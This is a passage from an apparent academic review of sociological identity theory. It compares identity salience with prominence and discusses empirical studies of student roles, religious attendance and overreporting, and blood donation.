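The most direct solution would be to record people's choices repeatedly as they occur. Koschate and colleagues propose using writing style to detect which of two identities is active. They test this with a computer model that distinguishes people writing as parents from people writing as feminists. The model uses style because topics might only show what people were discussing. Each result covers one moment, but results from hundreds of posts by the same person could help estimate how often each identity becomes active. Even then, many posts would not reflect an open choice, since a person writing on a parenting forum has already chosen a place to act as a parent.

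Other researchers use ecological momentary assessment, contacting people repeatedly during their ordinary day to ask about their current state. *Temporal variations in gender identity* applies this method to gender and cites an earlier study in which more than 90 percent of participants showed significant daily variation in how masculine or feminine they felt. A single survey would miss this variation. But how masculine or feminine someone feels does not show which role they acted on, or whether they could have acted on another.

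To measure salience this way, researchers would have to ask each person many times which roles they could reasonably have acted on in the past hour and which they did act on. Suppose that when both roles are open to him, a man acts as a father 60 percent of the time and as a golfer the rest. If researchers recorded 50 such occasions and observed exactly that split, the 95 percent confidence interval for the father identity would run from about 46 to 74 percent. That range includes 50 percent, so they could not be confident that the father identity ranked first. With 100 occasions, the interval would run from about 50.4 to 69.6 percent, which barely excludes an even split.

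This calculation assumes that each choice is independent of the others. But a man who plays golf on Saturday may feel that he owes Sunday to his children, or he may get invited to play again. Having to report a hundred times whether he could have acted as a father may also lead him to act as one more often.

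## Is the most salient identity the one a person values most?

The most salient identity need not be the one a person values most. A woman may consider being a painter the most important thing about herself, yet spend most of her free evenings doing her friends' accounts. Her identity as a painter is more prominent, meaning that she says it matters more, but her identity as an accountant is more salient, because she is more likely to act on it.

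The difference affects how to explain the man's choice to spend his free afternoon at the zoo. He may value fatherhood more than golf, in which case his relationships might matter only because they led him to value it. If he would go to the zoo even though he valued golf more, his relationships would explain a choice that his values do not.

### Where the idea of prominence comes from

In *Identities and Interactions* (1966, revised 1978), the sociologists George McCall and J. L. Simmons proposed that people have a prominence hierarchy, a fairly stable ranking of their identities by importance. They also called it the ideal self, because it reflects what people want and how they would like others to see them.

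The sociologist Peggy Thoits, in a chapter for Serpe, Stryker and Powell's *Identity and Symbolic Interaction* (2020), lists five things that McCall and Simmons thought determine an identity's place in this ranking:

- how well the person lives up to their own standards in the role
- how much support they get for their performance from people who matter to the role
- how much of their self-esteem they have staked on the identity
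- how much they have invested in it materially, and what outside rewards, such as money, they get from it
- how much they enjoy acting on it for its own sake

McCall and Simmons used "commitment" to mean staking self-esteem on an identity, whereas Stryker uses it to mean the degree to which a person's relationships depend on having that identity. A painter could stake all her self-esteem on painting without knowing anyone through it. Support from other people is closer to Stryker's idea, but it can also come from friends she would keep if she gave up painting.

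The sociologist Rosenberg developed a similar idea, psychological centrality, in *Conceiving the Self* (1979). It concerns whether a part of the self is "central or peripheral, cardinal or secondary". He applied it to dispositions as well as identities, so a teacher might regard being honest as more central than being a teacher. Researchers now generally treat prominence, centrality and importance as the same thing and measure all three by asking people how much an identity matters to them.

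### What McCall and Simmons meant by salience

McCall and Simmons also had a salience hierarchy, but theirs ranked identities by how ready a person is to act on each one in the present situation. They called it the situational self and expected it to change much more than the prominence hierarchy. In their view, an identity's salience depends on its prominence, how much the person currently needs support for it, how much they want the rewards of acting on it, and whether the situation offers a good opportunity to do so.

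Suppose the painter has not sold anything for months and is sitting next to a gallery owner at dinner. She needs encouragement, would like a sale, and has a good opportunity to talk about her work. McCall and Simmons would expect her painter identity to be highly salient that evening and much less so at an accountants' meeting the next morning. Salience in Stryker's sense would hardly change between the two, because it is her probability of acting as a painter across all such situations.

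Thoits considers the two concepts remarkably similar, because both concern how likely a person is to use an identity. They may well be equivalent in a single situation. The larger disagreement is about what makes an identity salient. McCall and Simmons would look first at how much the painter values painting, while Stryker would look first at the relationships she would lose by giving it up. Both could be right, since her friendships with other painters might lead her to value painting more and so to act as a painter more often.

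### Four roles in student life

Stryker and Serpe (1994), in *Identity Salience and Psychological Centrality*, asked whether prominence and salience are the same, overlapping, or independent. They studied four roles among college students: student, friend, athlete (including in recreational sport), and participant in extracurricular activities.

To measure prominence, the researchers presented the four roles in six pairs and asked which role in each pair was more important to how the students thought about themselves. The answers gave a ranking for each student. To measure salience, the researchers asked which role the students would mention first, second, third and fourth in four situations, then averaged each role's ranks. The situations were meeting a new roommate, meeting someone at a party, meeting a friend of a close friend, and describing themselves to a speech class. A student who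 would mention athletics first to the roommate, second at the party, first to the friend's friend and last in class would give it an average rank of 2.

Prominence and salience correlated at about 0.61 for the athletic role and 0.55 for the extracurricular role, but only about 0.15 for the friend role and 0.08 for the student role. The results were nearly the same for men and women. A student who considered athletics important would therefore probably mention it early, but how important someone considered being a student barely predicted when they would mention it.

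Stryker and Serpe next tested whether commitment predicted salience and prominence, and whether these in turn predicted how much time students spent in each role. For roles where salience and prominence were independent, commitment predicted both, and both predicted time in the role, though both links were somewhat stronger for salience. For roles where they overlapped, salience and prominence explained much of the same variation in students' time. Salience was again somewhat more strongly linked to commitment and time, but prominence still contributed.

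Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that salience and prominence each correlate at 0.40 with the hours people spend on a role. Each alone then accounts for 16 percent of the variation in hours. If they correlate at 0.60 with each other, as for the athletes, together they account for only 20 percent, because they share 12 of those 16 percentage points. If they correlate at 0.08, as for the students, together they account for about 30 percent. A researcher who measured only one of them would miss a fifth of the explainable variation for the athletes and nearly half for the students.

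The four roles are not four independent tests, because a student could rank one higher only by ranking another lower, but the gap between 0.61 and 0.08 is still large. Stryker and Serpe had no clear explanation for the gap and advised researchers to measure both salience and prominence until someone found one.

### Which comes first?

If prominence and salience are correlated, either could be causing the other. A student may tell people that she wants to be a scientist because it matters to her, as McCall and Simmons would expect, but she may also come to care about it because she keeps telling people. *How Often Do You Think About Your Relationship With Nature?*, the study of environmental identity, raises a similar possibility to the second, that repeated activation may strengthen an identity over time. Both effects could occur together.

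Brenner, Serpe and Stryker (2014), in *The Causal Ordering of Prominence and Salience in Identity Theory*, tested these possibilities with a national panel of American undergraduate, graduate and professional students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, all from groups underrepresented in those fields. They measured prominence and salience in each of three semesters. For prominence, they used four questions, including whether being a scientist was an important part of the student's self-image. For salience, they used questions about mentioning the wish to be a scientist, like those in the science-student surveys described earlier.

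They used a cross-lagged analysis, which compares the effects that two things have on each other over time. In simplified form, it estimates two equations:

later salience = *a* × earlier salience + *b* × earlier prominence

later prominence = *c* × earlier prominence + *d* × earlier salience

Because the first equation includes earlier salience, it compares students who started out equally likely to mention science. If those who valued it more then became more likely to mention it, *b* is positive. The second equation compares students who started out valuing science equally, and *d* is positive if those who were more likely to mention it came to value it more. If prominence comes first, *b* should be positive and *d* close to zero. If salience comes first, the reverse should hold, and if each affects the other, both should be positive.

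According to Thoits's summary, the importance (prominence) of the science identity predicted its later salience, but salience did not predict later importance. The two were also closely associated within each semester, with values of 0.63, 0.56 and 0.47. Thoits calls these values correlations in one place and regression coefficients in another, so they may not be exactly comparable with correlations from other studies.

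The finding is good evidence for McCall and Simmons, especially since two of the researchers had developed the rival theory, but other explanations are possible. A student who gets a job in a laboratory might value science more at once but talk about it more only months later, when she has results to describe. The job would then have caused both changes, and prominence would only seem to have caused the later one. Surveys spaced semesters apart could also miss an effect of salience on prominence that takes days or decades. The students had all chosen science before the first survey, so the results may not apply to an identity such as parent, which someone can begin to enact before knowing how much they will value it.

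If prominence does come before salience, Stryker's sequence from commitment to salience probably needs a step in between. Friends in a laboratory may lead a student to value science, which may then lead her to bring it up. Or their questions may get her into the habit of talking about it. The 2014 results support the first route but do not rule out the second.

### Why the correlation varies so much

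Other researchers have found correlations between prominence and salience almost as varied as those in Stryker and Serpe (1994). Stets and Biga (2003) asked college students how important the natural environment was to them and when they would mention being an environmentalist to someone new. Gaunt and Scott asked couples to divide 100 points among eight identities by importance, then measured the salience of parent and worker by how early each appeared in a person's answers to "Who am I?". Parker and colleagues (2016) asked homeless men in Atlanta which roles mattered most to them and what they talked about most in five settings, such as with family or in a shelter. The table gives the correlations Thoits collected from these studies and Stryker and Serpe's.

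| Identity | Study | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete | Stryker and Serpe | 0.60 (men), 0.62 (women) |
| Extracurricular participant | Stryker and Serpe | 0.57 (men), 0.54 (women) |
| Worker | Gaunt and Scott | 0.37 (fathers), 0.44 (mothers) |
| Environmentalist | Stets and Biga | 0.43 |
| Parent | Gaunt and Scott | 0.20 (fathers), 0.19 (mothers) |
| Friend | Stryker and Serpe | 0.15 (men), 0.14 (women) |
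| Student | Stryker and Serpe | 0.09 (men), 0.07 (women) |
| Homeless | Parker and colleagues | 0.07 |

Brenner and DeLamater (2014) suggested that surveys make an identity's salience and its importance seem more closely related than they are. Someone who has just told a researcher that an identity matters a great deal may feel obliged to say they would mention it to others. This may raise some of the correlations, but it cannot explain why others are close to zero.

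Stryker and Serpe suggested that an identity's salience and its value to the person might correspond more closely if people have little choice about when to act on it. Thoits objected that the results do not fit this suggestion. Being a parent involves more obligation than any other identity in the table, yet its correlation is much lower than the one for athletics, which students can take up or drop as they like.

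Her own explanation is that the answers depend on whom researchers ask people to imagine meeting. Students are unlikely to tell a new roommate or a speech class that they are students, because those people already know. They are also unlikely to tell a close friend's friend that they are a friend. Their answers could therefore be much the same whether or not these identities mattered to them. None of the four audiences would already know that a student was an athlete, so students who cared about athletics had a reason to mention it. Brenner and colleagues asked about people such as coworkers and friends of relatives, who might well not know that the student hoped to become a scientist. This difference in audiences could explain why prominence and salience corresponded closely for science students but hardly at all for students in general.

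Thoits supports this explanation with telephone interviews from 2011. She had surveyed volunteers for Mended Hearts, an American organization whose members, mostly former heart patients, visit patients hospitalized with heart disease. The 80 volunteers whose interviews she analyzed gave the role an average importance of 8.4 out of 10. Her team asked 78 of them how likely they were to mention it to someone they met at a party or on vacation, and 57 said it depended. Many would wait until someone asked what they did, and others until the conversation turned to health. One woman who rated the role 9 worried that bringing it up unprompted would sound like bragging.

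Prominence still made some difference. Volunteers who were likely to mention the role rated its importance at 8.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for those who were unlikely to mention it. One woman said she would rather talk about being a mother, a wife and a worship leader at her church.

The explanation is plausible, but Thoits arrived at it after seeing the correlations, and the interviews concern only one identity. A better test would be to ask the same people about the same identity with different audiences. If prominence predicted whether students would mention being students to a stranger on a train, but not to a roommate, the difference in audience would very likely be the reason. The explanation also applies best to the studies that asked about first meetings. It accounts less well for the low figure for parents, because Gaunt and Scott asked them only to describe themselves.

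Salience and importance may differ for the homeless men. A man might talk about homelessness with his family, a doctor and shelter staff because he needs their help, and still not regard it as an important part of who he is. But he may have little choice about discussing it, so his answers might not show salience in Stryker's sense either.

### Choosing between two important roles

Morris used the imagined choice described earlier to separate prominence from salience. If people always acted on what they valued most, they would all have kept the role they had put first, but 43 percent did not.

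Participants also rated how far they agreed that each role was very important to them. Among the 1,049 who strongly agreed about the role they had put first, 647 chose it and 402 chose the other. Among the 231 who agreed, but not strongly, 89 chose the role they had put first. Prominence was therefore related to the choice, but many people chose the other role over one they had put first and given the highest possible rating.

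Morris also estimated how much each role's prominence changed the odds of choosing the first role, holding constant other answers such as the importance of the people in each role. Each additional point of prominence for the first role multiplied the odds by 1.67, which would raise the chance of choosing it from 50 to about 63 percent for someone otherwise equally likely to choose either role. Each additional point for the second role multiplied the odds by 0.52, which would lower that chance from 50 to about 34 percent.

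Morris concluded that salience and prominence are distinct, partly because a chi-square test of the ratings and choices gave a significant result. But a significant result on a chi-square test of independence is evidence that two variables are related, which is the opposite of how Morris interpreted it. The better argument for Morris's conclusion is that the relationship is weak, with an association of about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

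The weak association may exaggerate the difference between prominence and salience, because Morris asked for a second role as close as possible in importance to the first. If a man values being a son and being a student almost equally, he might choose either one on a given day, even if prominence and salience were the same. Asking people to choose between their most important role and their fifth would be a stronger test. If 43 percent still chose the less important role, it would be hard to argue that people simply act on what they value.

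The results are more informative about Stryker's own proposal. When Morris held the importance of the roles constant, people were more likely to choose the first role if the people they knew through it were important to them. Each additional point in their rating of how important those people were multiplied the odds of choosing the role by about 1.5. This is some evidence that relationships affect role choice in ways that do not depend entirely on how much a person values the role, at least if the imagined choice resembles a real one.

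### Would one construct do?

Gecas and Seff (1990) treated salience and centrality as essentially the same, and several other researchers have combined them. One reason to do so, besides convenience, is that the two correlate fairly highly for identities such as athlete, and measurement error makes the correlation look lower than it is. The observed correlation between two measures is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both measures had a reliability of 0.75, an observed correlation of 0.61 would imply a true correlation of about 0.81.

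Stryker and Serpe also suggested that salience and prominence might come to work in the same way once people become aware of an identity's salience. A person has to be aware of an identity to say how important it is, but can act on it without noticing. A man may bring up his military service in every conversation and be surprised when his daughter points it out. He might then conclude that being a veteran matters more to him than he thought, or decide that it doesn't and stop mentioning it. Either way, what he values and what he does would move closer together. Since survey questions make people think about what they would do, surveys might mostly measure salience and prominence after the two have merged.

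If the most salient identity is the one a person values most, it is puzzling that surveys so often find that the two differ. Measurement error cannot account for this. With reliabilities of 0.75, correcting for it would raise the correlation between salience and importance for the student role only from 0.08 to about 0.11. Morris's participants also had to consider both roles before choosing between them, and many still chose the one they had ranked second.

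Morris measured awareness by asking whether people rarely thought about the role and whether they lacked clear feelings about it. Awareness did not reliably predict their choices, but this result does not test Stryker and Serpe's suggestion that awareness strengthens the connection between prominence and salience. Testing that would require checking whether importance predicts choice better among people who are more aware of the role, a comparison Morris's models did not include.

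The order that Brenner and colleagues found also favors keeping two constructs, because a single construct could not come before itself. However, there may be only one construct, which the importance questions measure more accurately. Answers to those questions would then predict later answers about mentioning science better than the other way around. This could explain the results for science students, but not why the importance of being a student or a friend had so little to do with how soon people would mention it.

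Researchers also use importance and salience to explain different things, which is another reason to distinguish them. Thoits notes in *Comparisons of Three Salience Constructs*, which a later section discusses, that one line of research connects importance to physical and mental health, while identity theory connects salience, the readiness to use an identity, to acting on it. In *Prominence–Salience Combinations and Self-Esteem*, Markowski and Serpe (2021) asked whether a match between the two matters for self-esteem. Researchers need separate measures to ask that question, or to study the painter who spends her evenings on other people's accounts.

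The case for two constructs therefore seems stronger, although the size of the difference is uncertain because some of the lowest correlations come from asking people whether they would mention something their listeners already knew. Either measure would probably do for predicting how much time students spend on sport. Given Gaunt and Scott's low correlations, the choice could matter a good deal for predicting how much time parents spend with their children.

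Morris's results also complicate the idea of merging measures just because they correlate. The importance of a role (prominence) correlated at 0.44 to 0.50 with the importance of the people in it (affective commitment), but only at 0.12 to 0.15 in absolute value with the imagined choice (salience). If correlation were enough reason to combine two constructs, researchers would have to combine prominence with affective commitment before combining it with salience. They could then no longer ask whether relationships make people value an identity.

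### How researchers still mix the terms

Thoits points out that dictionaries define "salient" with words such as "important" and "prominent", so readers who do not check Stryker's definition may assume that a salience hierarchy ranks identities by importance. As Morris observed, Thoits herself had used the terms interchangeably in a 2012 article, where she defined salience as the subjective importance of a role.

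In *The role of parental identity in experiencing climate change anxiety*, Pinho (2025) still attributes to Stryker the view that people organize their identities in a hierarchy of importance, and predicts that people will put more time and effort into the more central ones. Pinho asked 2,055 Portuguese parents to divide 100 percent among their identities according to importance. They gave an average of 28.6 percent to being a parent, and those who gave it more reported slightly more environmentally friendly behavior. The correlation was 0.07, which accounts for about half a percent of the variation in that behavior.

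This low figure does not count against Stryker's theory, because Pinho measured prominence rather than salience. People can also recycle for reasons unrelated to having children. A study of role choice would need a measure of salience and a behavior that clearly belongs to the parent role, such as spending a free afternoon with the children.

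## Does a salient religious identity predict religious activity?

People with a more salient religious identity report spending more time on religious activities. Stryker and Serpe (1982) found this in *Commitment, Identity Salience, and Role Behavior*, the first test of the links between commitment, salience and behavior. It is harder to show that these people actually spend more time on religion, because people who consider religion important also tend to exaggerate how often they go to church.

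Religion is a good subject for testing Stryker's theory because most American adults can decide for themselves whether to go to church, and going takes time they could spend in another role, for example by playing tennis with friends.

### The Indianapolis survey

The data came from a survey that Stryker ran in Indianapolis in 1977 and 1978. According to Indiana University, it was a standardized interview with 300 residents aged 18 to 64 about their roles, self-esteem, jobs, marriages, religiosity and weekly activities. Stryker used an area probability sample, which means selecting places at random and then interviewing people who live there. The sample left out black residents and anyone 65 or older, so the results may not apply to them.

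Stryker and Serpe measured commitment by people's relationships with others they knew through religious activities. They also measured how much time people spent in the religious role and how much of their time they would prefer to give it. According to the encyclopedia article *Identity Theory*, greater commitment went with greater salience of the religious identity, and greater salience went with more time in the role, both actual and preferred.

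### Why preferred time matters

The theory explains choices, but the time people spend on religion depends partly on things they do not choose. Suppose a devout nurse has to work every Sunday, while a man with little interest in religion goes to church each week because his wife would be upset if he stayed home. Judged by time spent at church, the man seems more religious. If a researcher asked how they would like to spend their time, the nurse would probably choose more time at church and the man less.

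Asking how people would distribute their time also comes fairly close to asking about role choice, since an extra hour at church has to come from something else. But people may not act on the preferences they state. A man may say he would like to spend six hours a week at church and then play golf every free Sunday. The 1982 result is stronger because salience was related to both measures, which have different weaknesses. However, people reported both in the same interview that measured salience, so someone who wanted to give consistent answers could have made all three agree.

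### What one interview per person cannot show

The survey was cross-sectional, meaning that it measured everything at one time, so its results cannot distinguish Stryker's sequence from its reverse. To use invented numbers, if commitment correlates with salience at 0.5, salience correlates with time at 0.4, and commitment affects time only through salience, then commitment and time should correlate at 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. The expected correlation is also 0.20 if spending time at church makes people think of themselves as religious, which then leads them to make religious friends. Because it is 0.20 again if salience causes both of the others, a researcher who finds that correlation has no reason to prefer any of the three explanations.

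The reverse sequence is quite plausible for religion. A couple might start going to church because it runs a good nursery, and two years later most of their friends might be people they met there. Those friendships would be a result of religious activity, whatever effect they had later.

The definition of commitment makes this problem worse. Someone who takes part in no religious activities cannot know anyone through them, so they score zero on both commitment and time. Enough people like this would produce a correlation between the two even if friendships made no difference to how often churchgoers attend. Comparing only people who already take part could avoid this, although a sample of 300 might not include many of them.

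Stryker and Serpe combined the two kinds of commitment into one measure, so their results also can't show whether knowing a hundred parishioners slightly has the same effect as having two close friends in the congregation.

### Separating the identity from the behavior

The devout nurse would score low on any measure of religiosity that counted attendance at church services. The sociologist Dale Wimberley argued in 1989 that researchers should measure two separate things in a case like hers. The first is religious norm adherence, which is how well a person does what their religion expects. Wimberley took this idea from the sociologists Charles Glock and Rodney Stark, who had divided religiosity into several dimensions, such as belief, worship and knowledge. The second is religious identity salience, which Wimberley defined as the importance of the religious identity relative to the person's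 other identities. This definition is closer to prominence than to salience in Stryker's terms.

Wimberley proposed that a person's religious identity strongly influences how far they follow religious norms and which ones, but that its influence depends on what they stand to gain or lose from each behavior. The nurse would lose almost nothing by saying grace at home but could lose her job by attending church on Sundays, so she might say grace every day and never go to church. If an insurance agent with a weak religious identity finds most of his customers in the congregation, he might go to church every Sunday but never say grace at home, where nobody sees whether he does.

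Wimberley's proposal implies that when identity and behavior diverge like this, they should move closer together once the unusual obstacle or reward disappears. The nurse should start going to church if she no longer has to work Sundays, and the agent should go less often after he retires. If the nurse still stayed home, that would count against the proposal, provided the researcher had identified her work schedule as the obstacle beforehand. A researcher who looked for obstacles only afterward could always find one to explain why a devout person stayed home.

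### Comparing survey answers with diaries

Testing these predictions requires knowing who actually went to church. The sociologist Philip Brenner, who later worked with Serpe and Stryker on whether prominence comes before salience, compared the usual survey questions with time diaries. In a time diary, people report what they did on a recent day without being asked specifically about church.

Brenner (2011), in *Exceptional behavior or exceptional identity*, compared survey and diary measures of church attendance in the United States, Canada and a range of European countries, using data from 1975 to 2008. American attendance was roughly 35 to 45 percent in surveys but 24 or 25 percent in diaries from the most recent decade, about the same as in several European countries. The American gap between surveys and diaries ranged from 10 to 18 percentage points. Even in Ireland, where attendance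 was high, the gap was only about four to eight points. Brenner concluded that Americans are more unusual in their religious identity than in their churchgoing.

These figures mostly compare different groups of respondents. A 2005 Canadian survey allowed a better test because it collected both a diary and an answer about attendance from the same people. In *Identity as a Determinant of the Overreporting of Church Attendance in Canada*, Brenner (2012) analyzed the responses of 2,816 people who described a Sunday within 48 hours. Interviewers collected the diary near the start of the telephone interview and asked about attendance near the end, so people were unlikely to match one answer to the other.

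| How often people said they attended | Diary shows church that Sunday | Diary shows no church |
|---|---|---|
| At least once a week | 242 | 309 |
| At least once a month | 58 | 263 |
| Less often or never | 26 | 1,918 |

About 19 percent claimed to attend at least weekly, but the diaries showed only 12 percent at church. Of the 551 people who claimed weekly attendance, 309 (56 percent) had not gone on the Sunday they described.

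Some of those 309 were probably regular churchgoers who were ill that weekend or who attend on another day. Brenner cites an American estimate that about 8 percent of regular attenders never go on Sunday, which would be 44 of the 551. If the other 507 went on 80 percent of Sundays, about 101 of them would have been absent. Together, these two reasons would explain about 145 of the 309 cases, fewer than half. Brenner made a different adjustment, counting a quarter of the apparent overreporters as accurate, and still classified 42 percent of those who claimed weekly attendance as overreporters.

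### Who overreports?

Brenner predicted overreporting from the prominence of the religious identity, which he measured by how important people said their religious or spiritual beliefs were to how they live. People who said "very important" had 47 times the odds of overreporting of those who said "not very" or "not at all", and people who said "somewhat important" had 5.5 times the odds. These figures hold constant age, income, religious affiliation, region and several other things. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 47 times the odds is not 47 times the chance.)

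Brenner then made two comparisons to test whether identity explained the overreporting. Among people whose diaries showed no church attendance, those who considered religion very important had 67 times the odds of claiming to attend weekly. If people overreported only because they forgot, overreporters would consider religion no more important than other people who stayed home do. Among people who claimed to attend weekly, Brenner found no reliable difference between overreporters and actual attenders in how important they considered religion, as expected if identity leads people either to attend or to say that they do.

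The second result is weaker than it looks because very few people who claim weekly attendance also call religion unimportant, which makes the estimate extremely imprecise. Based on its 95 percent confidence interval, people who consider religion very important could have anywhere from about one-fortieth to 11 times the odds of being overreporters rather than attenders.

Rounding could also explain part of the first result. A woman who attends church three Sundays out of four may well answer "every week", and because she goes so often, she probably considers religion important. Someone who attends only at Christmas would have to exaggerate much more to give that answer. Brenner treats such rounding as part of the identity process because it makes the answer fit how the person sees themself, but people also round answers that have nothing to do with their identities.

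The pattern appears in the United States too. In Brenner's *Identity Importance and the Overreporting of Religious Service Attendance* (2011), religious importance predicted both reported attendance and overreporting. The American evidence is less direct because the diaries and the attendance question came from different surveys. Brenner had to estimate statistically what the people asked about attendance would have recorded in diaries.

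### Identity or embarrassment?

A simpler explanation is that people exaggerate to make a good impression on the interviewer. The Public Religion Research Institute tested this by asking some Americans about religion by telephone and others online. According to Christianity Today (2014), 17 percent of white evangelicals said online that they rarely went to church, compared with 9 percent of those who spoke to an interviewer. For black Protestants the figures were 24 and 14 percent. The differences were larger, at 17 to 18 points, among Catholics, white mainline Protestants and people with no religious affiliation.

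The identity explanation does not easily account for the result for unaffiliated people, since most of them presumably have little religious identity to express. They may have been embarrassed to tell a stranger that they never attend services. The smaller difference among evangelicals is less of a problem for the explanation. Only 17 percent of them said online that they rarely attend, so their difference could not have exceeded 17 points even if nobody had said so by telephone.

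Embarrassment in front of an interviewer cannot fully explain overreporting either, because people also overreport exercise in web surveys, where there is no interviewer. In the Canadian survey, where everyone spoke to an interviewer, the odds of falsely claiming weekly attendance were only about a quarter as high for unaffiliated people as for Protestants. Both motives may matter. An unaffiliated man might avoid saying "never" out of embarrassment, but he would need a religious identity to say "every week".

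### Why this threatens the 1982 result

Stryker and Serpe relied on people's own reports of how they spent their time. If people with a highly salient religious identity exaggerate more than others, salience could be related to reported time without affecting actual time. Suppose that 25 of 100 people with a highly salient religious identity went to church last Sunday, and so did 25 of 100 people with a less salient one. If another 25 people in the first group falsely say they went, but only two in the second group do, a survey will show attendance of 50 percent against 27 percent, even though actual attendance was the same.

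Asking about preferred time does not avoid this problem. A diary cannot disprove someone's answer about how much time they would like to spend at church, but the same wish to appear religious could affect that answer.

### Does an exaggerated answer count as acting on the identity?

A defender of Stryker's theory could reply that people who overreport are enacting their religious identity in the interview. An interview is a social situation, so a person with a salient religious identity should be more likely to present themself as religious there. Brenner's explanation, which follows the sociologists Hadaway, Marler and Chaves, supports this reply. They argued in 1998 that people take the question about attendance to be about whether they are the sort of person who goes to church, and try to answer that question truthfully. The Dish's *I Know What You Did Last Sunday* (2014) quotes Brenner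 saying the same about Muslims who overreport how often they pray.

This reply explains the exaggeration but gives little support to the prediction about role choice. Going to church on Sunday morning means giving up golf, sleep or an extra shift, whereas a man can tell an interviewer that he attends every week and still play golf every Sunday. If his claim counted as religious activity, he would be evidence for the theory whether or not he went to church.

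The diaries are better evidence that identity affects what people do on Sunday. If Brenner is right that overreporters and attenders value religion about equally, the share of weekly attendance claims that are true should be the same however important people consider religion. That share was 44 percent in Canada. Suppose that 45 percent of people who consider religion very important claim to go weekly, compared with 5 percent of those who do not. Then 19.8 percent of the first group and 2.2 percent of the second would have been at church on a given Sunday. The difference would shrink from 40 percentage points to about 18, but people in the first group would still be nine times as likely to be there.

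This estimate depends on Brenner's imprecise comparison between overreporters and attenders, and it concerns prominence rather than salience. Brenner did not ask people how likely they were to bring up their religion with a stranger, or anything else that would measure salience separately from churchgoing. Since prominence and salience can differ a good deal, we cannot tell from the diaries how much of the relationship Stryker and Serpe found in Indianapolis would remain if they had measured actual church attendance.

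## Does identity salience predict giving blood, money and time?

People who identify more strongly as blood donors or volunteers usually intend to give more, and several studies found that they also gave more. It is less clear that the identity causes the giving, because people also come to see themselves as donors by donating.

Like going to church, giving is voluntary for most people and takes time or money that they could use in another role. Blood centers also record each donation, so researchers who use those records do not have to worry that people with a strong identity exaggerate how much they give.

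Blood donation is a hard case for Stryker's theory in one respect, though, because donors normally never meet their counterparts, the patients who receive the blood. Only blood center staff, other donors, and friends or relatives who know about the donations can treat someone as a donor.

### Callero's survey of blood donors

For *Role-Identity Salience* (1985), the sociologist Peter Callero mailed a questionnaire to a sample of blood donors. He analyzed 658 replies and used the answers to predict how many donations people had made six months later.

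Donors with a more salient donor identity had more relationships based on giving blood, and other people expected more of them as donors. They were also more likely to define themselves as donors and to see other people in terms of the role. When Callero used these measures together to predict later donations, salience, self-definition and relationships were all significant.

This supports both steps of Stryker's sequence, from relationships to salience and from salience to behavior. But relationships also predicted donations when salience was in the same equation so, as in the science-student surveys, commitment does not seem to affect behavior only through salience. A woman might give blood mainly because two colleagues offer her a lift to the center, whether or not she would tell a stranger that she is a donor.

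With 658 people, a correlation as small as 0.08 would be significant at the 5 percent level, so a significant result may still be small. Everyone in the sample had also given blood before, so the results concern why some donors give again, not why people start. Donors who return a questionnaire about donating probably also have stronger donor identities than those who don't, which would leave less variation for salience to explain.

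### Does Callero's scale measure salience?

Callero measured salience with five statements. People score higher if they agree that blood donation is an important part of who they are, that they would feel a loss if they had to give it up, or that being a donor means more to them than just donating blood. They score lower if they agree that they rarely think about giving blood or that they have no clear feelings about it.

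None of these statements measures how likely people are to bring up donating, or to give blood when they could do something else. The one about importance measures prominence. The one about loss resembles Stryker's idea of commitment, but it concerns losing the activity rather than the people, so someone who always gives blood alone could strongly agree with it. The two that lower the score resemble Morris's measure of awareness.

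Someone could therefore score high without having a salient identity in Stryker's sense. For example, a man might be proud of having given blood fifty times but now spend every free evening rehearsing with a band.

Researchers still use versions of the scale. In *Satisfaction, Identity Salience, and Volunteer Role Identity*, 227 Spanish volunteers rated statements such as "Volunteering is an important part of who I am". They also rated how important volunteering was to their personal and social lives, and ranked it among five other roles they had listed. Both the importance rating (standardized coefficient 0.34) and the rank (0.28) predicted scores on the scale. The researchers treated the rank as a sign of how readily people use the identity. But the volunteers ranked their roles by importance, so the rank seems to be a second measure of prominence.

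Callero's result is best read as evidence about a mixture of prominence and salience. It still gives Stryker some support, especially if valuing an identity makes people readier to act on it, as Brenner and colleagues' results for science students suggest. To separate the two, researchers could give donors both Callero's statements and the usual question about what they would tell a stranger, and see which better predicts the blood center's records.

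### What identity adds to attitudes and social pressure

*Helping Behavior as Role Behavior* (Callero, Howard and Piliavin, 1987) treated helping as something people do in a role, with a social structure and a history behind it. Much earlier psychological research on helping had concerned emergencies, such as whether a bystander helps someone who collapses. A theory of how people respond to a stranger's sudden need would leave out most of what brings a regular blood donor to her fifteenth appointment at a center where the staff know her name.

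An identity might still be unnecessary to explain her behavior. According to the theory of reasoned action, which the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen set out in 1975, people do what they intend to do, and their intentions depend on two things. The first is their attitude toward the behavior, or how good or bad they think it would be to do it. The second is the subjective norm, the pressure they feel from people who matter to them. In simplified form:

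intention = *a* × attitude + *b* × subjective norm

The weights *a* and *b* differ between behaviors and groups of people. For example, a man may think that giving blood is worthwhile but know that his wife worries he will faint. Whether he intends to give then depends on how much weight he gives each consideration. Ajzen later added perceived behavioral control, which is how capable people think they are of performing the behavior, and called the result the theory of planned behavior. Perceived control can affect behavior directly as well as through intention.

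If this theory is complete, being a donor can matter only by changing a person's attitude, the pressure they feel or their sense of control. Charng, Piliavin and Callero (1988) tested whether identity could improve on the theory of reasoned action in predicting blood donation. *Identity and Personality Influences on Donating Money, Time, and Blood* (White, Poulsen and Hyde, 2017) lists the 1988 study among those in which identity significantly improved the prediction of intentions.

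Identity salience might predict giving because it reflects a difference between people that questions about attitudes and social pressure would miss. Suppose Rosa and Tom both think that giving blood is good, and both have families who approve. Tom doesn't think of himself as a donor, and feels no discomfort when he forgets about it for a year. Rosa does, so a year without giving would conflict with how she sees herself.

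Estimates of how much identity adds vary. White and colleagues cite a 1998 review by Conner and Armitage, which found that identity explained an additional 1 percent of the variation in intentions on average. A later meta-analysis, which Leske, Strodl and Hou (2017) cite in *Predictors of dieting and non-dieting approaches among adults living in Australia*, put the average at 6 percent. For blood donation, Armitage and Conner (2001) found an additional 8 percent.

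These percentages probably leave out part of identity's effect. If becoming a donor improves Rosa's opinion of donating, that will raise her intention to give, but researchers will credit the increase to her attitude. The percentages may also be too high if people try to keep their answers about identity and intention consistent.

### From intending to give to giving

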